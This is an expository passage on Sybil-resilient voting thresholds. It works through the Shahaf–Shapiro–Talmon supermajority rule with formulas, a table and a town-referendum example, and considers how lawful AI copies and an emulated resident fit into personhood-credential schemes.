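A different approach is to accept that some votes are false and make it harder to change existing policy. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, ask how large a majority a proposal needs so that false voters can't push it through. Their rule treats the status quo differently from the alternative, so Conitzer's theorem doesn't apply to it.

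Suppose a share *s* of all the votes is false. The remaining 1 − *s* are genuine, and half of those is (1 − *s*)/2. In the worst case, every false vote supports the proposal. Without a majority of the genuine votes, it can then receive at most

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = (1 + *s*)/2

of the total. If the law requires more than that, any proposal that passes must have a genuine majority behind it. A lower threshold would not be safe, because all the false voters and slightly fewer than half of the genuine ones could reach it.

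False voters could also try to block a proposal that most genuine voters want. If they all vote against it, the genuine voters can supply at most 1 − *s* of the total, even if they are unanimous. They can pass it only if

1 − *s* > (1 + *s*)/2,

which means that *s* must be less than one third.

Suppose the town counts 125,000 votes and 25,000 of them are false, so *s* is 0.2. A proposal then needs more than 60 percent of the count, or at least 75,001 votes. If all the false voters support it, it still needs a majority of the genuine votes, 50,001 of 100,000. If they all oppose it, it needs 75,001 genuine votes, just over 75 percent.

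| False share of all votes | Share of all votes needed | Share of genuine votes needed if all false votes oppose the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | More than 50% | More than 50% |
| 5% | More than 52.5% | More than 55.3% |
| 10% | More than 55% | More than 61.1% |
| 20% | More than 60% | More than 75% |
| 30% | More than 65% | More than 92.9% |
| One third | More than 66.7% | Impossible |

This rule would have protected the town if the airport's 4,001 extra votes had been false. Those votes would have made up 3.8 percent of the 104,001 total, and the airport, which had 52,001 votes, would have needed 54,002 to win.

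The rule protects genuine voters only when they want to keep the status quo. If false voters make up one third of the electorate, they can block every change, including one that would remove them from the roll. The rule is also awkward for choosing a mayor, since somebody has to fill the post. Shahaf and colleagues extend their method to choices among several options, but one option must always be the status quo.

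The town would also need to know *s*, the share of voters who are false. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters and adding a margin for error. If 200 of 1,000 sampled voters were false, *s* would probably be between 17.5 and 22.5 percent, and the town could set the threshold at 61.25 percent to be safe. But the estimate is reliable only if the check can identify false voters, and they suggest looking at a voter's Facebook profile, which an AI system could now invent.

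Low turnout causes another problem, because the proof assumes that everyone votes. Suppose all 25,000 false voters vote but only half of the 100,000 genuine voters do. With the threshold still at 60 percent, a proposal needs 45,001 of the 75,000 votes. The false voters could pass it with 20,001 genuine voters, about 40 percent of those who turned out.

A higher threshold would be safer but could make change almost impossible. *Safe Voting* (2020), which extends the method to elections where some people abstain, gives an example with three genuine voters and two false ones. If a proposal needs more than 90 percent of the votes, the false voters can't force a change. But a proposal they oppose would need 19 genuine votes to pass, and there are only three genuine voters.

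### When the copies are not counterfeit

Personhood credentials and Sybil-resilient thresholds protect a vote from false participants. Neither would stop a manufactured electorate, because a copy that the law recognises as a voter is not a false participant. If the 4,001 AI voters in the town are lawful, the false share *s* is zero and the threshold is a simple majority. The airport then wins by 52,001 votes to 52,000.

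The town could still set the threshold as though the copies were false voters. This would stop the airport, but it would also deliberately give lawful voters less power, much as a ceiling on AI votes would. The town would need another justification for that, since the proof only justifies protecting genuine voters from false ones.

Conitzer's rule would work against lawful copies, because it makes extra votes useless no matter who casts them. But a town that used it would have to settle nearly every referendum by flipping a coin.

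Adler and colleagues use "person" to mean a human being and take no position on whether AI systems should count as persons. Their credentials would keep AI copies out of an election meant for humans, but would also exclude Nora, the emulated resident, because she can't appear at the town hall in a human body. If the law gave her a vote, the town would have to find another way to enrol her.

The number of votes would then depend on how the town enrolled Nora's copies. If her credential were a secret number stored in her memory, each of her 999 copies would start with the same number. All 1,000 would produce the same pseudonym in the referendum, so the system would accept only one ballot from them. This would enforce a simple form of vote-sharing without a search for hidden copies. But if the law entitled each copy to its own credential, the same system would correctly certify 1,000 voters.
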